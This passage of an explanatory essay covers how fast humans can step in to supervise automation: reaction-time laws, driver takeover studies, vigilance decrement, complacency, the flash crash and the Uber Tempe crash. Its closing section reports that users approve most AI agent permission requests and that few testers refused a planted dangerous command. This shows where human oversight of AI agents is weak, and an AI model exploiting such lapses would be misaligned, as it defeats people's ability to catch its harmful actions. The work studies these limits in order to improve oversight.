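*T* = *a* + *b* log₂(*n* + 1)

*T* is the reaction time and *n* is the number of equally likely signals, each with its own response. The constant *a* is the time taken by the parts of the task that do not depend on the number of signals, and *b* is the time added per bit of information. One bit is enough to decide between two equally likely possibilities. The extra 1 accounts for the person's uncertainty about whether any signal will come.

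Suppose that *a* is 65 ms and *b* is 150 ms. These constants are illustrative, chosen so that a single signal gives the familiar figure:

- With one possible signal, *T* = 65 + 150 × log₂ 2 = 65 + 150 = 215 ms.
- With seven possible signals, *T* = 65 + 150 × log₂ 8 = 65 + 450 = 515 ms.

Responding to one of seven alternatives therefore takes about 2.4 times as long as responding when there is only one. Going from seven to fifteen would add only 150 ms more, because the logarithm grows slowly. According to Warne, a 2018 review by Proctor and Schneider confirmed that the law holds across decades of experiments.

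The formula is unsuited to predicting how quickly an operator will deal with a plant failure, because participants in these experiments know every possible signal and have learned a response to each. When a fault is unfamiliar, *n* is unknown, and the operator may have to invent the response.

### One glance at the road

A study of drivers came closer to the situation of someone who has stopped following an automated system. In *Rapid Holistic Perception and Evasion of Road Hazards*, Wolfe, Seppelt and colleagues (2020) studied how much a driver can understand from a single look at the road. According to MIT News' *Study measures how fast humans react to road hazards*, 49 people watched short clips from dashboard cameras, some of which showed a hazard, such as a moose running into the road or a load falling off a truck.

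A flash of visual noise came before and after each clip. In one test, people then pressed a toy brake pedal if they had seen a hazard and the accelerator if they had not. In another, they turned a toy wheel left or right to show how they would avoid it. The first clip lasted 750 ms. Each correct answer shortened the next clip and each wrong one lengthened it, so the length settled near the point where each person began to make mistakes.

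| Age group | Viewing time needed to detect a hazard | Viewing time needed to choose a direction |
|---|---|---|
| 20 to 25 | 220 ms | 388 ms |
| 55 to 69 | 403 ms | 605 ms |

The younger drivers' times look almost identical to Laming's 220 and 384 ms, but Laming's figures measure the time from signal to response, whereas the driving figures are the lengths of video people needed to see. People could keep thinking after the clip ended. The study did not measure how long they took to press the pedal or turn the wheel, and it did not include looking up from a phone.

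Age made a much larger difference here than in the button test. The older drivers needed 183 ms more to detect a hazard and 217 ms more to choose a direction. The two studies used different tasks and age groups, so they cannot show exactly why. But the result suggests that the small effect of age on simple reactions is a poor guide to how older people cope with a complicated scene.

MIT News cites an estimate that drivers who are already watching the road take about 1.5 seconds to physically avoid a hazard after detecting it, roughly seven times the 215 ms figure. These drivers may also see the hazard developing. In *When do real road hazards become predictable?*, Song and Wolfe (2026) test the claim, common to several theories, that avoiding a collision requires predicting it several seconds ahead. If this claim is right, a driver who looks up at the last moment has lost the chance to predict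 the collision as well as the time it takes to look up.

### Why the slowest responses matter most

An average can hide the slow responses that cause accidents. Safety depends on how often a response takes longer than the time budget, which is the time between the first detectable sign of a failure and the last moment at which action still helps.

Suppose operators have 3 seconds to respond to an alarm. With one alarm, every operator responds in 2 seconds, so no response is late. With another, 95% respond in 1 second and 5% take 10 seconds. The second alarm has the shorter average response time, 1.45 seconds, but one response in 20 comes too late.

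Real response times have a long slow tail of this kind, because people can respond only so fast but can take almost any amount of time longer. *Growing a Neural Network in Breadth, Depth, and Time* (2026) reports response times from 514,200 trials in which people sorted images into ten categories by clicking a label. These times include finding the right label and moving the mouse, which probably added about a second.

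| Response time | Share of trials |
|---|---|
| Under 1 second | 6.9% |
| 1 to 1.5 seconds | 44.3% |
| 1.5 to 2 seconds | 24.6% |
| 2 to 3 seconds | 15.0% |
| Over 3 seconds | 9.1% |

The median response time was just under 1.5 seconds. A 3-second limit, about twice the median, would still have missed about one response in 11. Some of the slow trials were probably lapses of attention, but difficulty seems to have contributed too. Images that slowed people down also tended to take a neural network longer to process, although the correlation was weak, at about 0.29. If difficulty also slows people at work, their slowest responses will come in the cases where speed matters most.

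Laboratory averages usually leave out many of the slowest responses. Woods and colleagues counted only presses between 110 and 1,000 ms after the target, so slower presses counted as misses. They also excluded 19 people with unexplained poor accuracy, who had responded validly to only 65% of targets on average. These rules are sensible for measuring how fast people can be, but a safety engineer needs to know about the late and missing responses they exclude. Even the remaining participants gave no valid response to 2.9% of targets, in a four-minute test during which they had nothing else to do.

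Engineers have drawn the same conclusion for cars. *Over to you, automation* (2017), a Space Daily report on research by Alexander Eriksson and Neville Stanton, advises designers to accommodate the full range of drivers' response times instead of the mean or median.

### What the figure leaves out

A button test removes almost everything that makes a real intervention take seconds or minutes, including surprise. In Rotorua, people knew that another bull's-eye would appear within two seconds. They were about 28 ms faster after the longest wait than after the shortest, presumably because they grew more certain that the next one was coming. They also slowed by 9 ms between the first 20 trials and the last 20. The operators at Yokkaichi never had to take over during the 35-day run and had no regular signal to anticipate.

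The test doesn't require diagnosis either, because a green panel has only one meaning. But the Yokkaichi operators who phoned a colleague still had to work out whether anything was wrong.

The operator must then choose what to do. Stopping the program, changing its target or leaving it alone can each be right, depending on the circumstances, and the wrong choice may make things worse. In a simple reaction test, the person has already chosen how to respond before the light comes on.

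Finally, the person being tested already has a finger on the button. Someone supervising a machine may have to look up, find the right display, reach for a control or type in a new setting. A driver has to get both hands back on the wheel before steering. A plant operator who enters the correct setting at once must still wait for the liquid to respond.

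## How long it takes to step in

A real intervention includes several steps that a button test leaves out, and their times add up. If damage will follow at time *D* after the first detectable sign of trouble, the intervention works only if:

*t*(notice) + *t*(understand) + *t*(decide) + *t*(act) + *t*(effect) ≤ *D*

The last part, *t*(effect), is the wait for the machine to respond. The first four depend on the supervisor and must fit inside the time budget, *D* − *t*(effect).

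A car at 30 metres a second (108 km/h) travels 6.5 metres in 215 ms, not much more than its own length. In 2.5 seconds, a plausible time for the human parts of an intervention, it travels 75 metres. The table breaks down those 2.5 seconds using illustrative figures and adds the braking, assuming hard braking at 7 m/s².

| Part of the intervention | Time | Distance travelled |
|---|---|---|
| Notice the warning | 0.5 s | 15 m |
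| Understand what is ahead | 1.0 s | 30 m |
| Decide to brake | 0.5 s | 15 m |
| Move a foot to the pedal and press | 0.5 s | 15 m |
| Wait for the car to stop | 4.3 s | 64 m |
| Total | 6.8 s | 139 m |

Suppose the car warns its driver seven seconds before it would hit a stationary obstacle, which is 210 metres away at this speed. Hard braking takes 64 metres, which leaves 146 metres, or a time budget of 4.9 seconds, for the driver to start braking. Milder braking at 3 m/s² takes 150 metres and reduces the time budget to two seconds. Researchers who study cars usually call the whole seven seconds the time budget, but a driver who waits that long to brake will hit the obstacle.

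The sum is a simplification, since people can move a foot towards the brake while still working out what is ahead. It is mainly useful for finding the slowest part, which differs between a car and a chemical plant.

### Measured takeover times

Most measurements come from experiments with cars that drive themselves until the driver has to take over. Zhang, de Winter and colleagues (2019), in *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving*, collected 520 average takeover times from 129 studies with 4,556 participants. The averages ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds, with a mean of 2.72 seconds. A car moving at 30 metres a second travels 82 metres in that time.

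The shortest and longest times came from very different tasks. In one experiment, people who had to brake for a conspicuous red stop sign took 0.87 seconds on average. In another, drivers who saw a 60-second countdown took almost 20 seconds. Drivers with time to spare check their mirrors and adjust their seats before they take over, so Zhang and colleagues distinguish how fast people can respond from how fast they want to. In studies that tested both a long and a short warning, drivers took 1.35 seconds longer on average with the long one. Takeover times therefore partly reflect how much time drivers thought they had.

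Several other conditions made a difference of a second or more:

- Holding a phone or another device added 1.33 seconds.
- Taking over for the second time in an experiment was 1.00 second faster than the first time.
- A warning by sound or vibration was 1.41 seconds faster than one that drivers could only see, though few studies compared them.
- Having closed eyes added 1.19 seconds, again in only a few studies.

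Age had no consistent effect. Conditions with a longer average response time also had a wider spread (correlation 0.82), so whatever delays the typical driver is likely to delay the slowest drivers even more.

Eriksson and Stanton (2017), in *Take-over time in highly automated vehicles*, studied takeovers without urgency because these will be common on ordinary trips, for instance when a car reaches its motorway exit. In a simulator, 26 drivers either read a newspaper or watched the system, then took control when it prompted them. The prompts came at random intervals of 30 to 45 seconds, according to The Engineer's *UK team flags importance of transition time for driverless cars*. Drivers took between 1.9 and 25.7 seconds to take control, according to the University of Southampton's *'Takeover time' in driverless cars crucial to safety* (2017). At 30 metres a second, a car would travel 57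 metres in the shortest time and 771 metres in the longest.

Drivers who had been reading were slower, and their times varied more. Nothing forced anyone to hurry, so the experiment can't show how quickly the slowest driver could have taken over. But it shows that a warning long enough for an emergency test may be too short for an ordinary handover, in which people expect to finish what they are doing.

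Takeover times were much shorter in a test with a real car. Morales-Alvarez, Marouf and colleagues (2021), in *Real-World Evaluation of the Impact of Automated Driving System Technology*, put 14 people in a Toyota that steered itself along a straight test track with no other traffic. At 30 or 50 km/h, a sound signalled them to take over while they were watching the road or busy with something else.

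| What the driver was doing | Average at 30 km/h | Average at 50 km/h |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing else | 0.82 s | 0.76 s |
| Naming the colours of words on a phone | 1.23 s | 1.13 s |
| Feeling for screws in a bag of chocolate balls | 1.41 s | 1.38 s |
| Typing a text backwards on a phone | 1.59 s | 1.35 s |

These averages are close to simple reaction times with an arm movement added. The sound always came 30 seconds after the system started driving, and drivers could switch the system off just by putting their hands on the wheel. The road was straight and empty, so they had almost nothing to understand or decide. Even so, typing on a phone nearly doubled the time at the lower speed.

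The track study used a real car, as did only five of the 129 studies in the 2019 meta-analysis. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2026), a review of 100 articles, cites an analysis of 1,143 takeovers reported by four vehicle manufacturers. Each manufacturer's average was between 0.83 and 3.10 seconds. These figures don't suggest that people respond more slowly in real cars than in simulators, but they provide little evidence about how quickly someone who has stopped paying attention would respond.

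Experiments also give people far more practice at taking over than real driving would. *Adaptive Time Budgets for Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transition* (2025) describes a simulator experiment at Delft University of Technology in which each driver faced nine takeover requests, each after only 30 to 60 seconds of automated driving. The owner of a reliable car might go months without an urgent request. Since one earlier takeover makes the next about a second faster, laboratory averages probably understate the time a driver would need in a first real emergency. Most experiments give the driver a clear request to take over. When a car gives no timely warning, as in the fatal Uber crash of 2018, the driver has to notice the danger first.

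The studies that Liang and colleagues tabulated recommend warning drivers 5 to 15 seconds ahead. Experiments most often use seven seconds, although one study found that too long at 80 km/h and suitable only at 100 to 130 km/h. Drivers may mistake a very early warning for a false alarm and ignore it. Liang and colleagues therefore suggest that the car predict how long its driver will need and add a margin. They estimated the margin by subtracting the average takeover time in each study from the recommended warning time. On average, drivers took 2.65 seconds to first touch the controls, and the margin was another 6 seconds.

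### Taking control and regaining it

Takeover time ends when the driver puts a foot on the brake, but the driver may still be steering badly or looking in the wrong place. In *Transfer from Highly Automated to Manual Control*, Schwarz, Brown and colleagues measured steering and gaze as well as takeover time, using a large moving simulator at the University of Iowa. Twenty people answered trivia questions on a tablet while the car drove itself towards road works, missing lane markings, a sharp curve or a slow vehicle. They took over an average of 4.13 seconds after a warning, but their steering took up to 30 seconds to settle, and many needed more than 20 seconds to return to a normal pattern of looking at the road.

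The researchers concluded that drivers may be vulnerable for 15 to 25 seconds after they take over. A car moving at 30 metres a second travels 450 to 750 metres in that time.

Part of this delay comes from the way gaze was measured. The measure was the estimated time until a driver had spent 70% of the previous 17 seconds looking ahead. A driver who had been looking only at the tablet, then took over and never looked away from the road, would still need 12 seconds to reach 70%. The steering results don't have this problem. But no new hazard appeared during the vulnerable seconds, so the experiment can't show whether drivers would have missed one.

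Recordings from real traffic show that danger grows after the driver takes over. In *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving*, Wang and Zhou (2026) analysed 6,206 takeovers in cars that control speed and steering while the driver supervises. When drivers took over by braking or steering, 65.6% began before the system had switched off, usually by a small fraction of a second.

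In 2,031 cases, the car was still gaining on the vehicle ahead when the system switched off. Time to collision is the gap between the vehicles divided by the speed at which it is closing. In 78.5% of these cases, it fell lower in the five seconds after the system switched off than in the five seconds before. Conflicts typically took about 2.1 seconds to resolve, and about a quarter lasted more than five seconds.

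This does not mean that the drivers responded badly. If *s* is the gap, *c* the closing speed and *b* how much harder the driver is braking than the vehicle ahead, the time to collision changes at the rate:

−1 + *s*·*b*/*c*²

The time to collision starts to rise only when *b*, the amount by which the driver brakes harder than the vehicle ahead, is greater than *c*²/*s*, where *c* is the closing speed and *s* is the gap. If the gap is 40 metres and the closing speed is 10 metres a second, the time to collision is 4 seconds, and the driver would have to brake more than 2.5 m/s² harder than the vehicle ahead to raise it at once. Braking only 2 m/s² harder would still prevent a crash, with 15 metres to spare, but the time to collision would fall at first. This delay is the wait for the effect in the intervention sum, and it can be dangerous even when the driver has done everything right.

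The recordings came from people whose cars ran open-source driving software, some of whom contributed their own trips. They may be more interested in the technology, and perhaps more attentive, than most drivers. Many of these takeovers also had no request from which to time the driver's response, so the study measures what happened around the takeover, not how long the driver took to notice the problem.

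Faster takeovers are not always better. *Systematic review and meta analysis of take over time from automated driving* (2025), which covers 51 studies, found that shorter takeover times were associated with harder braking and swerving, more wandering within the lane and somewhat more crashes. Haste may cause some of these crashes, but a dangerous situation could also cause both a fast response and a crash.

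In both meta-analyses, drivers took longer to take over when they had more time to do so. The 2025 analysis associated urgent requests with 36.7% longer takeover times, whereas the 2019 analysis found that people responded faster in urgent situations. The two analyses may have classified urgency differently. The 2019 result is safer to rely on because it is easier to explain and appeared in more than one type of analysis.

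Martens and Zhang, who helped produce the 2019 analysis, noted in *Transition from automated to manual driving* (2020) that the analysis covered how long people took to take over but not how well they drove afterwards.

### Learning the state of a slow process

A driver who looks up can see most of what matters at once, but no single gauge shows the state of a distillation column, because that state depends on what has happened over the past hour, including valve movements whose effects have not yet appeared. In a process plant, understanding the situation can therefore take the operator longer than all their other steps in intervening combined.

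The operators Bainbridge described came in 15 to 30 minutes early. This habit is a useful measure of how long skilled people thought they needed before they were ready to take control. Fifteen minutes is about 330 times the average takeover time in the driving experiments, although the operators were not responding to an emergency.

Plants usually allow more time as well, but not always enough. Suppose the liquid in a column will leave its permitted range in 20 minutes, and a valve adjustment takes 8 minutes to bring it back, which leaves a time budget of 12 minutes. An operator who has followed the column all morning and can identify the cause in 3 minutes has plenty of time, but one who must first spend 15 minutes reading the records will act too late, even if they diagnose the problem correctly and react quickly.

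The slow response also makes a correct adjustment look the same as a failed one for several minutes. If the operator loses patience and turns the valve again, both corrections take effect together and the level overshoots. An experienced operator knows how long to wait. Driving doesn't prepare operators for this, because a car starts to slow almost as soon as the driver brakes.

### One person supervising several machines

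If a machine can run alone for a while, its supervisor can attend to another. Olsen and Goodrich, in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, measure a robot's independence by its neglect time, which is how long a person can leave it alone before its performance drops too far. The number of machines that one person can manage is the fan-out:

fan-out = NT/IT + 1

Fan-out, the number of machines one person can supervise, is NT/IT + 1. The neglect time (NT) is how long a machine can run alone, and the interaction time (IT) is how long the person must then attend to it before it can run alone again. With a neglect time of 120 seconds and an interaction time of 30 seconds, the fan-out is 120/30 + 1 = 5. While the person spends 30 seconds on one machine, the other four run by themselves. By the time the person has attended to those four, the first needs help again.

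On this schedule, each machine takes up 30 seconds in every 150, or 20% of the person's time, so five machines leave no time free. Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, cite several studies in which performance fell significantly once operators were busy for more than 70% of the time. Staying within that limit would reduce the number of machines from five to three.

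Machines also have to wait. One may need help while the person is busy with another, or the person may be free but not notice that it needs help. Cummings and Mitchell add both delays to the interaction time:

fan-out = NT/(IT + WT) + 1

WT is the waiting time. Suppose a machine typically waits 15 seconds in the queue and another 45 seconds for the person to notice it. The fan-out falls to 120/(30 + 60) + 1 = 2.3, so the same person can manage only two machines.

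In an experiment to measure the delays, 12 people, most with military or flying experience, each supervised four simulated drones on a bombing mission. The drones flew themselves, but the participants had to change their plans when targets or threats changed. Each person completed two 30-minute sessions, one with 7 such changes and one with 13. Including the waiting times reduced the estimated number of drones a person could manage by 36% to 67% in the busier session. Not noticing the need to step in accounted for 63% of the waiting in the calmer session and 72% in the busier one.

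The amount of capacity lost depended on the planning software. One version highlighted future periods when several drones would need attention at once and suggested changes to the schedule. Its users spent so much time trying to perfect the schedule that they neglected drones that needed help immediately. The loss was smallest, 36%, with a version that armed and fired the weapons automatically unless the user objected within 30 seconds.

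The automatic version also had the most serious failures. *Mitigation of Human Supervisory Control Wait Times through Automation Strategies* (Mitchell, Cummings and Sheridan, 2005), the fuller account of the experiment, reports that this version did best on several measures but more often destroyed a friendly target by mistake. When a machine acts unless someone objects, failing to notice has the same effect as approving. Only three people used each version, so the differences between versions are tentative. The finding that people often fail to notice a waiting machine is firmer, because these failures caused the most delay in both sessions.

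Giving machines more independence does not necessarily solve the problem. Raising the neglect time from 120 to 600 seconds increases the simple fan-out from 5 to 21. But a person with 21 machines looks at each less often, and if each waits an average of 3 minutes for attention, the fan-out falls to 600/(30 + 180) + 1, or slightly less than 4.

The fan-out estimate also holds only if the machines need help independently of one another. If a shared network fails and all five need the same person at once, the last will wait two minutes before the person gets to it. A drone that can circle safely may be able to wait that long, but a car at 30 metres a second would travel 3.6 kilometres. The time allowed for each machine therefore has to cover both the wait in the queue and the person's response.

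### Processes too fast for a person

Some machines act so quickly that a person cannot check one decision before the machine makes the next. Amaritei, Blackadder and colleagues (2026), in *(hu)Man vs. Machine*, measured a delay of 277 ms between sensing and acting in the software of a student racing car. They cite typical reaction times of 600 to 700 ms for people who are already driving, and as long as 6 to 8 seconds for someone who has to take control without knowing the situation. A person could still order such a car off the track, but could not react in time to correct its steering in a bend.

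Automated trading is faster still. During the flash crash of 6 May 2010, US share prices plunged and largely recovered within minutes. One of the contracts traded that day was the E-Mini, a future that follows the S&P 500 share index. According to a joint account by the two federal market regulators, high-frequency traders, whose computers can buy and sell in fractions of a second, traded more than 27,000 E-Mini contracts in the 14 seconds before 2:45:27 p.m., many of them with one another. That is about 1,900 a second, or more than 400 in the time it takes a person to press a button in response to an expected light.

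Nobody could have judged those trades one at a time. A second later, the exchange's software detected the danger of a further fall and paused trading in the contract for five seconds. When trading resumed, the price steadied and then began to rise.

People had still shaped the event through the settings they chose beforehand. A large investor had started a program to sell 75,000 contracts, set to keep its sales at 9% of the volume traded in the previous minute, whatever the price. As other computers traded more, the program sold faster. The exchange disputed how much this sale contributed to the crash. The program ran for about 20 minutes, which was long enough for a person to intervene, although the individual trades happened too fast for that.

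People at the exchanges also cancelled more than 20,000 trades made at prices at least 60% away from the shares' values a few minutes earlier. They could do this because a trade is a record that an exchange can reverse. A supervisor cannot undo a collision or a chemical release in the same way.

People supervise a process this fast by choosing limits in advance, letting a machine enforce them, and deciding afterwards whether to restart and what to repair. An automatic pause can also give them time to respond that they would not otherwise have. In June 2010, regulators approved a rule that paused trading in certain shares for five minutes if the price moved 10% within five minutes. Although a five-second pause had been enough to interrupt the computers, the longer pause gave people a chance to find out what was happening.

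## Why people miss failures in reliable systems

A supervisor who gets no warning has to notice the failure themselves. This gets harder as the machine becomes more reliable, because the supervisor spends hours looking at readings that need no response. Attention fades during a long watch, and people also come to believe, often correctly, that the machine will work without their help.

### Mackworth's clock

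During the Second World War, the Royal Air Force wanted to know how long a radar operator could search for submarines before starting to miss them. The psychologist Norman Mackworth built a laboratory version of the job, which he described in *The Breakdown of Vigilance during Prolonged Visual Search* (1948). Each person sat alone for two hours and watched a pointer move around a blank dial, one step a second and 100 steps to the circle. Twelve times every half-hour, at intervals of 45 seconds to 10 minutes, the pointer jumped twice the usual distance and the person had to press a key.

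People caught about 84% of the double jumps in the first half-hour, 74% in the second, 73% in the third and 72% in the fourth. Psychologists call this decline in detecting rare signals the vigilance decrement. Most of it came between the first half-hour and the second, and Bainbridge took her half-hour limit on close monitoring from Mackworth's work. Detection gets worse after half an hour but doesn't collapse, since people still caught nearly three-quarters of the signals at the end of the watch.

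Mackworth also found that detection held up when people alternated half an hour of watching with half an hour of rest, or when he told them after each signal whether they had caught it. A telephone call midway through the watch asking them to do better restored their performance for a while.

### Exhaustion, boredom or expectation

One explanation is that watching uses up a limited supply of attention faster than the watcher can replace it. Warm, Parasuraman and Matthews (2008) defend this view in *Vigilance Requires Hard Mental Work and Is Stressful*. People rate these dull tasks as demanding and finish them more stressed than they began. Their performance also falls more steeply when events come quickly or when they must compare each event with a standard held in memory, and Mackworth's clock task had both features. The effect of the telephone call is harder to explain this way, because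 a few words of encouragement should not restore attention that has run out, although they might persuade people to use attention they had held in reserve.

Others attribute the decline to underload, arguing that the task is too monotonous to hold attention, so people start thinking about something else, as pilots do on long automated flights. People report more unrelated thoughts as a watch goes on. But more demanding tasks often increase the decline, whereas they should reduce it if boredom were the whole cause.

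The third explanation is that people may arrive expecting frequent signals, discover that they are rare, and start to demand stronger evidence before reporting one. This involves no loss of attention. Colquhoun and Baddeley (1964) had people practise with either frequent or rare signals before the same watch. Those who had practised with frequent signals, and so had to revise their expectations more, showed the larger decline.

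Signal detection theory shows how large this effect could be. Suppose each step of the pointer leaves an impression whose strength varies around 0 for an ordinary step and around *d* for a double jump, with a standard deviation of 1 in both cases. If a share *p* of the steps are double jumps, a person who wants to make as few errors as possible should report a jump only when the impression is stronger than:

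*x* = *d*/2 + ln((1 − *p*)/*p*)/*d*

If *d* = 3, someone who expects one step in 10 to be a double jump should set the threshold at 2.23 and will catch 78% of the jumps. On Mackworth's clock, the true rate was 12 in 1,800 steps, or one in 150. Someone who has learned this rate should raise the threshold to 3.17 and will catch only 43%, even though their eyesight and effort haven't changed.

False alarms would fall too, from 1.3% of ordinary steps to less than 0.1%. Researchers can use this to test the two explanations. A tired watcher should confuse signals with ordinary events more often, whereas a watcher whose expectations have changed should report signals less often, whether or not one is present. In many experiments detections and false alarms do fall together. Some fast, memory-heavy tasks also seem to show a real loss of discrimination, but Thomson, Besner and Smilek (2016) argue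 that much of this loss may be a statistical artefact, because false alarms in these tasks start too close to zero to fall much further. Expectation probably accounts for a good part of the decrement, though researchers still dispute how much exhaustion adds.

A threshold that minimises the number of errors is also the wrong one if some errors are much worse than others. If missing a jump is 100 times as bad as a false alarm, the best threshold in the example drops to 1.63. The watcher then catches 91% of the jumps but raises about 90 false alarms every half-hour.

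### Complacency and automation bias

*Performance Consequences of Automation-Induced "Complacency"* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993) tested people who, unlike Mackworth's watchers, had a machine to rely on. In half-hour sessions on a simple flight simulation, volunteers steered and managed the fuel by hand while a program monitored the engine gauges and corrected faults. The program missed some faults, which the volunteers were supposed to notice and correct.

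For some people, the program dealt with the same number of faults every ten minutes, either 14 or 9 out of 16. For others, it switched between these two levels every ten minutes. People with the constant program detected about 33% of its failures, and people with the changing program detected about 82%. People seem to have learned that they could stop looking when the program's reliability was constant, but to have kept checking when it varied.

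In a second experiment, people only had to watch the gauges, and they caught nearly all the failures. Competing work therefore mattered as much as trust in the program. This result should be read with caution because even the better program failed twice every ten minutes. At Yokkaichi, nobody had to take over for weeks, and a run like that is hard to reproduce in a laboratory.

Complacency means checking a reliable automated system less often than its actual failure rate warrants. Automation bias is a related fault in decision-making, in which people follow an automated recommendation, or assume that no alert means no problem, without checking the underlying evidence. They commit an error of omission when they miss a problem because there was no alert, and an error of commission when they act on a wrong recommendation.

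In *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?*, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999) had students fly a simulated aircraft with accurate gauges. Some students also had a computer aid that pointed out events and recommended actions. When the aid failed to mention an event, those students missed it about 41% of the time, compared with 3% for students who had only the gauges. When the aid recommended something that the gauges contradicted, students followed it about 65% of the time.

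Parasuraman and Manzey (2010), in *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation*, trace complacency and automation bias largely to the same cause, which is that people shift their limited attention from the raw readings to work that seems to need it more. When nothing goes wrong, the choice seems justified, and they check even less the next time. The two problems overlap most clearly in errors of omission. Errors of commission sometimes also occur because people look at the contradictory reading but give it too little weight. Parasuraman and Manzey found both problems in experts as well as beginners, and concluded that simple practice does not cure complacency and that instructions do not prevent automation bias.

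### When checking less often is sensible

Calling operators "complacent" implies that they are at fault, and Neville Moray and Toshiyuki Inagaki argued in 2000 that experiments had not justified the charge. A person with three tasks sometimes has to look away from the gauges, and will miss a failure that begins and ends between looks even if the looks are perfectly timed. To show complacency, a researcher has to establish how often the person should have looked and compare that with how often they did, instead of counting missed failures.

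A rough standard is easy to derive. Suppose failures begin at random, λ times an hour on average, and each one does damage *L* unless someone looks within *D* hours. Each look costs *c*, counted in the other work it interrupts. A look can save the situation only if a failure began during the previous *D* hours, and the chance of that is about λ*D*. Looking is therefore worthwhile when:

λ · *D* · *L* > *c*

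If a machine fails once in 1,000 hours and leaves 15 minutes to act, a single check has about a 1 in 4,000 chance (λ*D*) of catching a failure in time. A check that takes one minute is therefore worthwhile only if a failure would set work back by more than 4,000 minutes, or about 67 hours. For a machine ten times as reliable, the threshold is about 667 hours. Someone who rarely checks a very reliable machine that can do only modest damage is using their time well.

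When a failure could kill someone, *L* is so large that looking is nearly always worthwhile, and the supervisor should look at least once every *D* hours. How often to look then depends on how quickly a failure becomes irreversible, and the rarity of failures no longer matters much. An operator at a slow chemical process can meet that standard by looking every ten minutes. A person supervising a car may need to look every second or two for an entire shift, and research on vigilance gives little reason to think that people can. If an organisation sets such a task without other protection, it deserves a good share of the blame for a lapse.

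Supervisors also have to estimate the failure rate, λ, usually from their own experience. After 1,000 hours without a failure, a supervisor still cannot rule out, with 95% confidence, a rate as high as three failures per 1,000 hours. A supervisor who has seen no failures can therefore be checking too little and still feel that they are checking the right amount.

### What an alarm is worth

An alarm seems to remove the need for constant looking, but rare failures create a problem for alarms too. Suppose that one check in 10,000 coincides with a real failure, that the alarm detects 99% of real failures, and that it also sounds in 1% of the checks when nothing is wrong. In a million checks:

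| | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real failure | 99 | 1 | 100 |
| No failure | 9,999 | 989,901 | 999,900 |
| Total | 10,098 | 989,902 | 1,000,000 |

Only 99 of the 10,098 alarms are real, or about one in 102. Healthy checks outnumber failures by almost 10,000 to one, so false alarms on just 1% of them account for the other 9,999.

An operator should treat such an alarm as a reason to investigate, not as proof of a fault. The alarm raises the probability of a failure about 98-fold, from 0.01% to 0.98%, but shutting down the plant on that basis would be a mistake 99% of the time. A second, independent test of the same quality would raise the probability to about half. Silence is far more informative, since only about one silent check in 990,000 misses a failure.

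By the same arithmetic, a designer can increase the share of alarms that are real mainly by reducing false alarms. Raising detection from 99% to 100% would barely change that share, but reducing the false-alarm rate from 1% to 0.01% would bring it to about half.

An operator who investigates 50 of these alarms has a 61% chance of finding nothing wrong in any of them, so daily experience can lead operators to ignore them. Bliss, Gilson and Deaton (1995) found that most people respond to roughly the share of alarms that they believe to be real. Their alarms were far more reliable than this one, but an operator with the same habit here would answer one alarm in 100 and leave about 98 of the 99 detected failures unattended. If each investigation takes a minute, answering every alarm requires less than two hours for each real failure found, which is a small amount of time to spend on preventing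 an explosion.

### The crash in Tempe

On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car driving itself through Tempe, Arizona, struck and killed a woman pushing a bicycle across the road. An operator employed to supervise the car was in the driver's seat. The US National Transportation Safety Board's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) reconstructs the last seconds before the crash from the car's data and an inward-facing camera.

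| Seconds before impact | The car | The supervisor |
|---|---|---|
| About 6 | Travelling at about 20 metres a second | Looks down to where her phone is |
| 5.6 | Radar first detects the pedestrian, and the software classifies her as a vehicle | Looking down |
| 5.2 to 1.5 | The software switches between "vehicle", "bicycle" and "other", and predicts no collision | Looking down |
| 1.2 | The software recognises an emergency and holds back the brakes | Looking down |
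| About 1 | Brakes still held back | Looks up at the road |
| 0.2 | An alert sounds, and the software plans a gradual slowdown | Looking at the road |
| 0.02 | The software gives up control | Starts to steer |

The software discarded the pedestrian's earlier positions every time it reclassified her, so it could not determine that she was walking into the car's lane. Its designers had also not programmed it to account for pedestrians crossing away from a crosswalk.

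Uber's software waited one second before braking very hard because engineers feared that the car would brake violently for hazards that did not exist. The delay gave the software time to check the hazard or the supervisor time to take over. The supervisor got no signal that the delay had begun, and even an attentive driver typically needs more than a second to avoid a hazard. If hard braking could no longer prevent the collision after the delay, the software did not brake hard to reduce the impact.

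The supervisor's phone was streaming a television show throughout the trip. While the car was moving, she spent 34% of the time looking down towards the phone, and she looked down 23 times in the last three minutes. She had completed the route 73 times in autonomous mode. About 23 minutes earlier, on the same stretch of road, she had looked down for 26.5 seconds without a break, and nothing had happened. Parasuraman and Manzey expect experience of this kind to reduce checking further.

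The NTSB calculated that an attentive supervisor would have had two to four seconds to begin responding, and would probably have avoided the crash or made it less severe. It named her failure to monitor the road as the probable cause. It also listed the company's weak risk assessment, poor oversight of its operators and lack of measures against complacency as contributing causes. Uber had removed several protections or left them unused:

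- It switched off Volvo's own collision warning and emergency braking whenever its software was driving, because the two systems' radars could interfere and the brakes could not rank competing commands. In Volvo's simulations, which assumed perfect sensors, its emergency braking avoided the collision in 17 of 20 variations.
- About five months earlier, it had removed the second employee from each car, which let it run more cars. The remaining person had to watch the road and also record unusual events on a tablet.
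- It had cameras pointing at its operators, but supervisors rarely reviewed the recordings. Investigators found no sign that anyone had reviewed hers before the crash.

The investigators describe her distraction as a typical effect of automation complacency. That stretches the term, since watching television against company rules is worse than misjudging how often to check the road. Looking away for five seconds was a fault by any reasonable standard, since a life was at stake and she had only a few seconds to act. But Uber had caught 18 operators breaking its phone rules between April 2017 and February 2018, so it had good reason to expect such lapses. It still relied on one person's unbroken attention as the main protection in an emergency.

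### Approving what AI agents do

People who supervise AI agents, programs that carry out multi-step tasks, often have to approve individual actions. Claude Code, a programming agent made by Anthropic, can ask permission before it runs a command. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of these requests, so they get very little practice at refusing. This figure alone does not show carelessness, because most commands are harmless and approving them is correct.

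Anthropic tested whether people would notice a bad request by having 1,053 paid testers do programming work and replacing one permission request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

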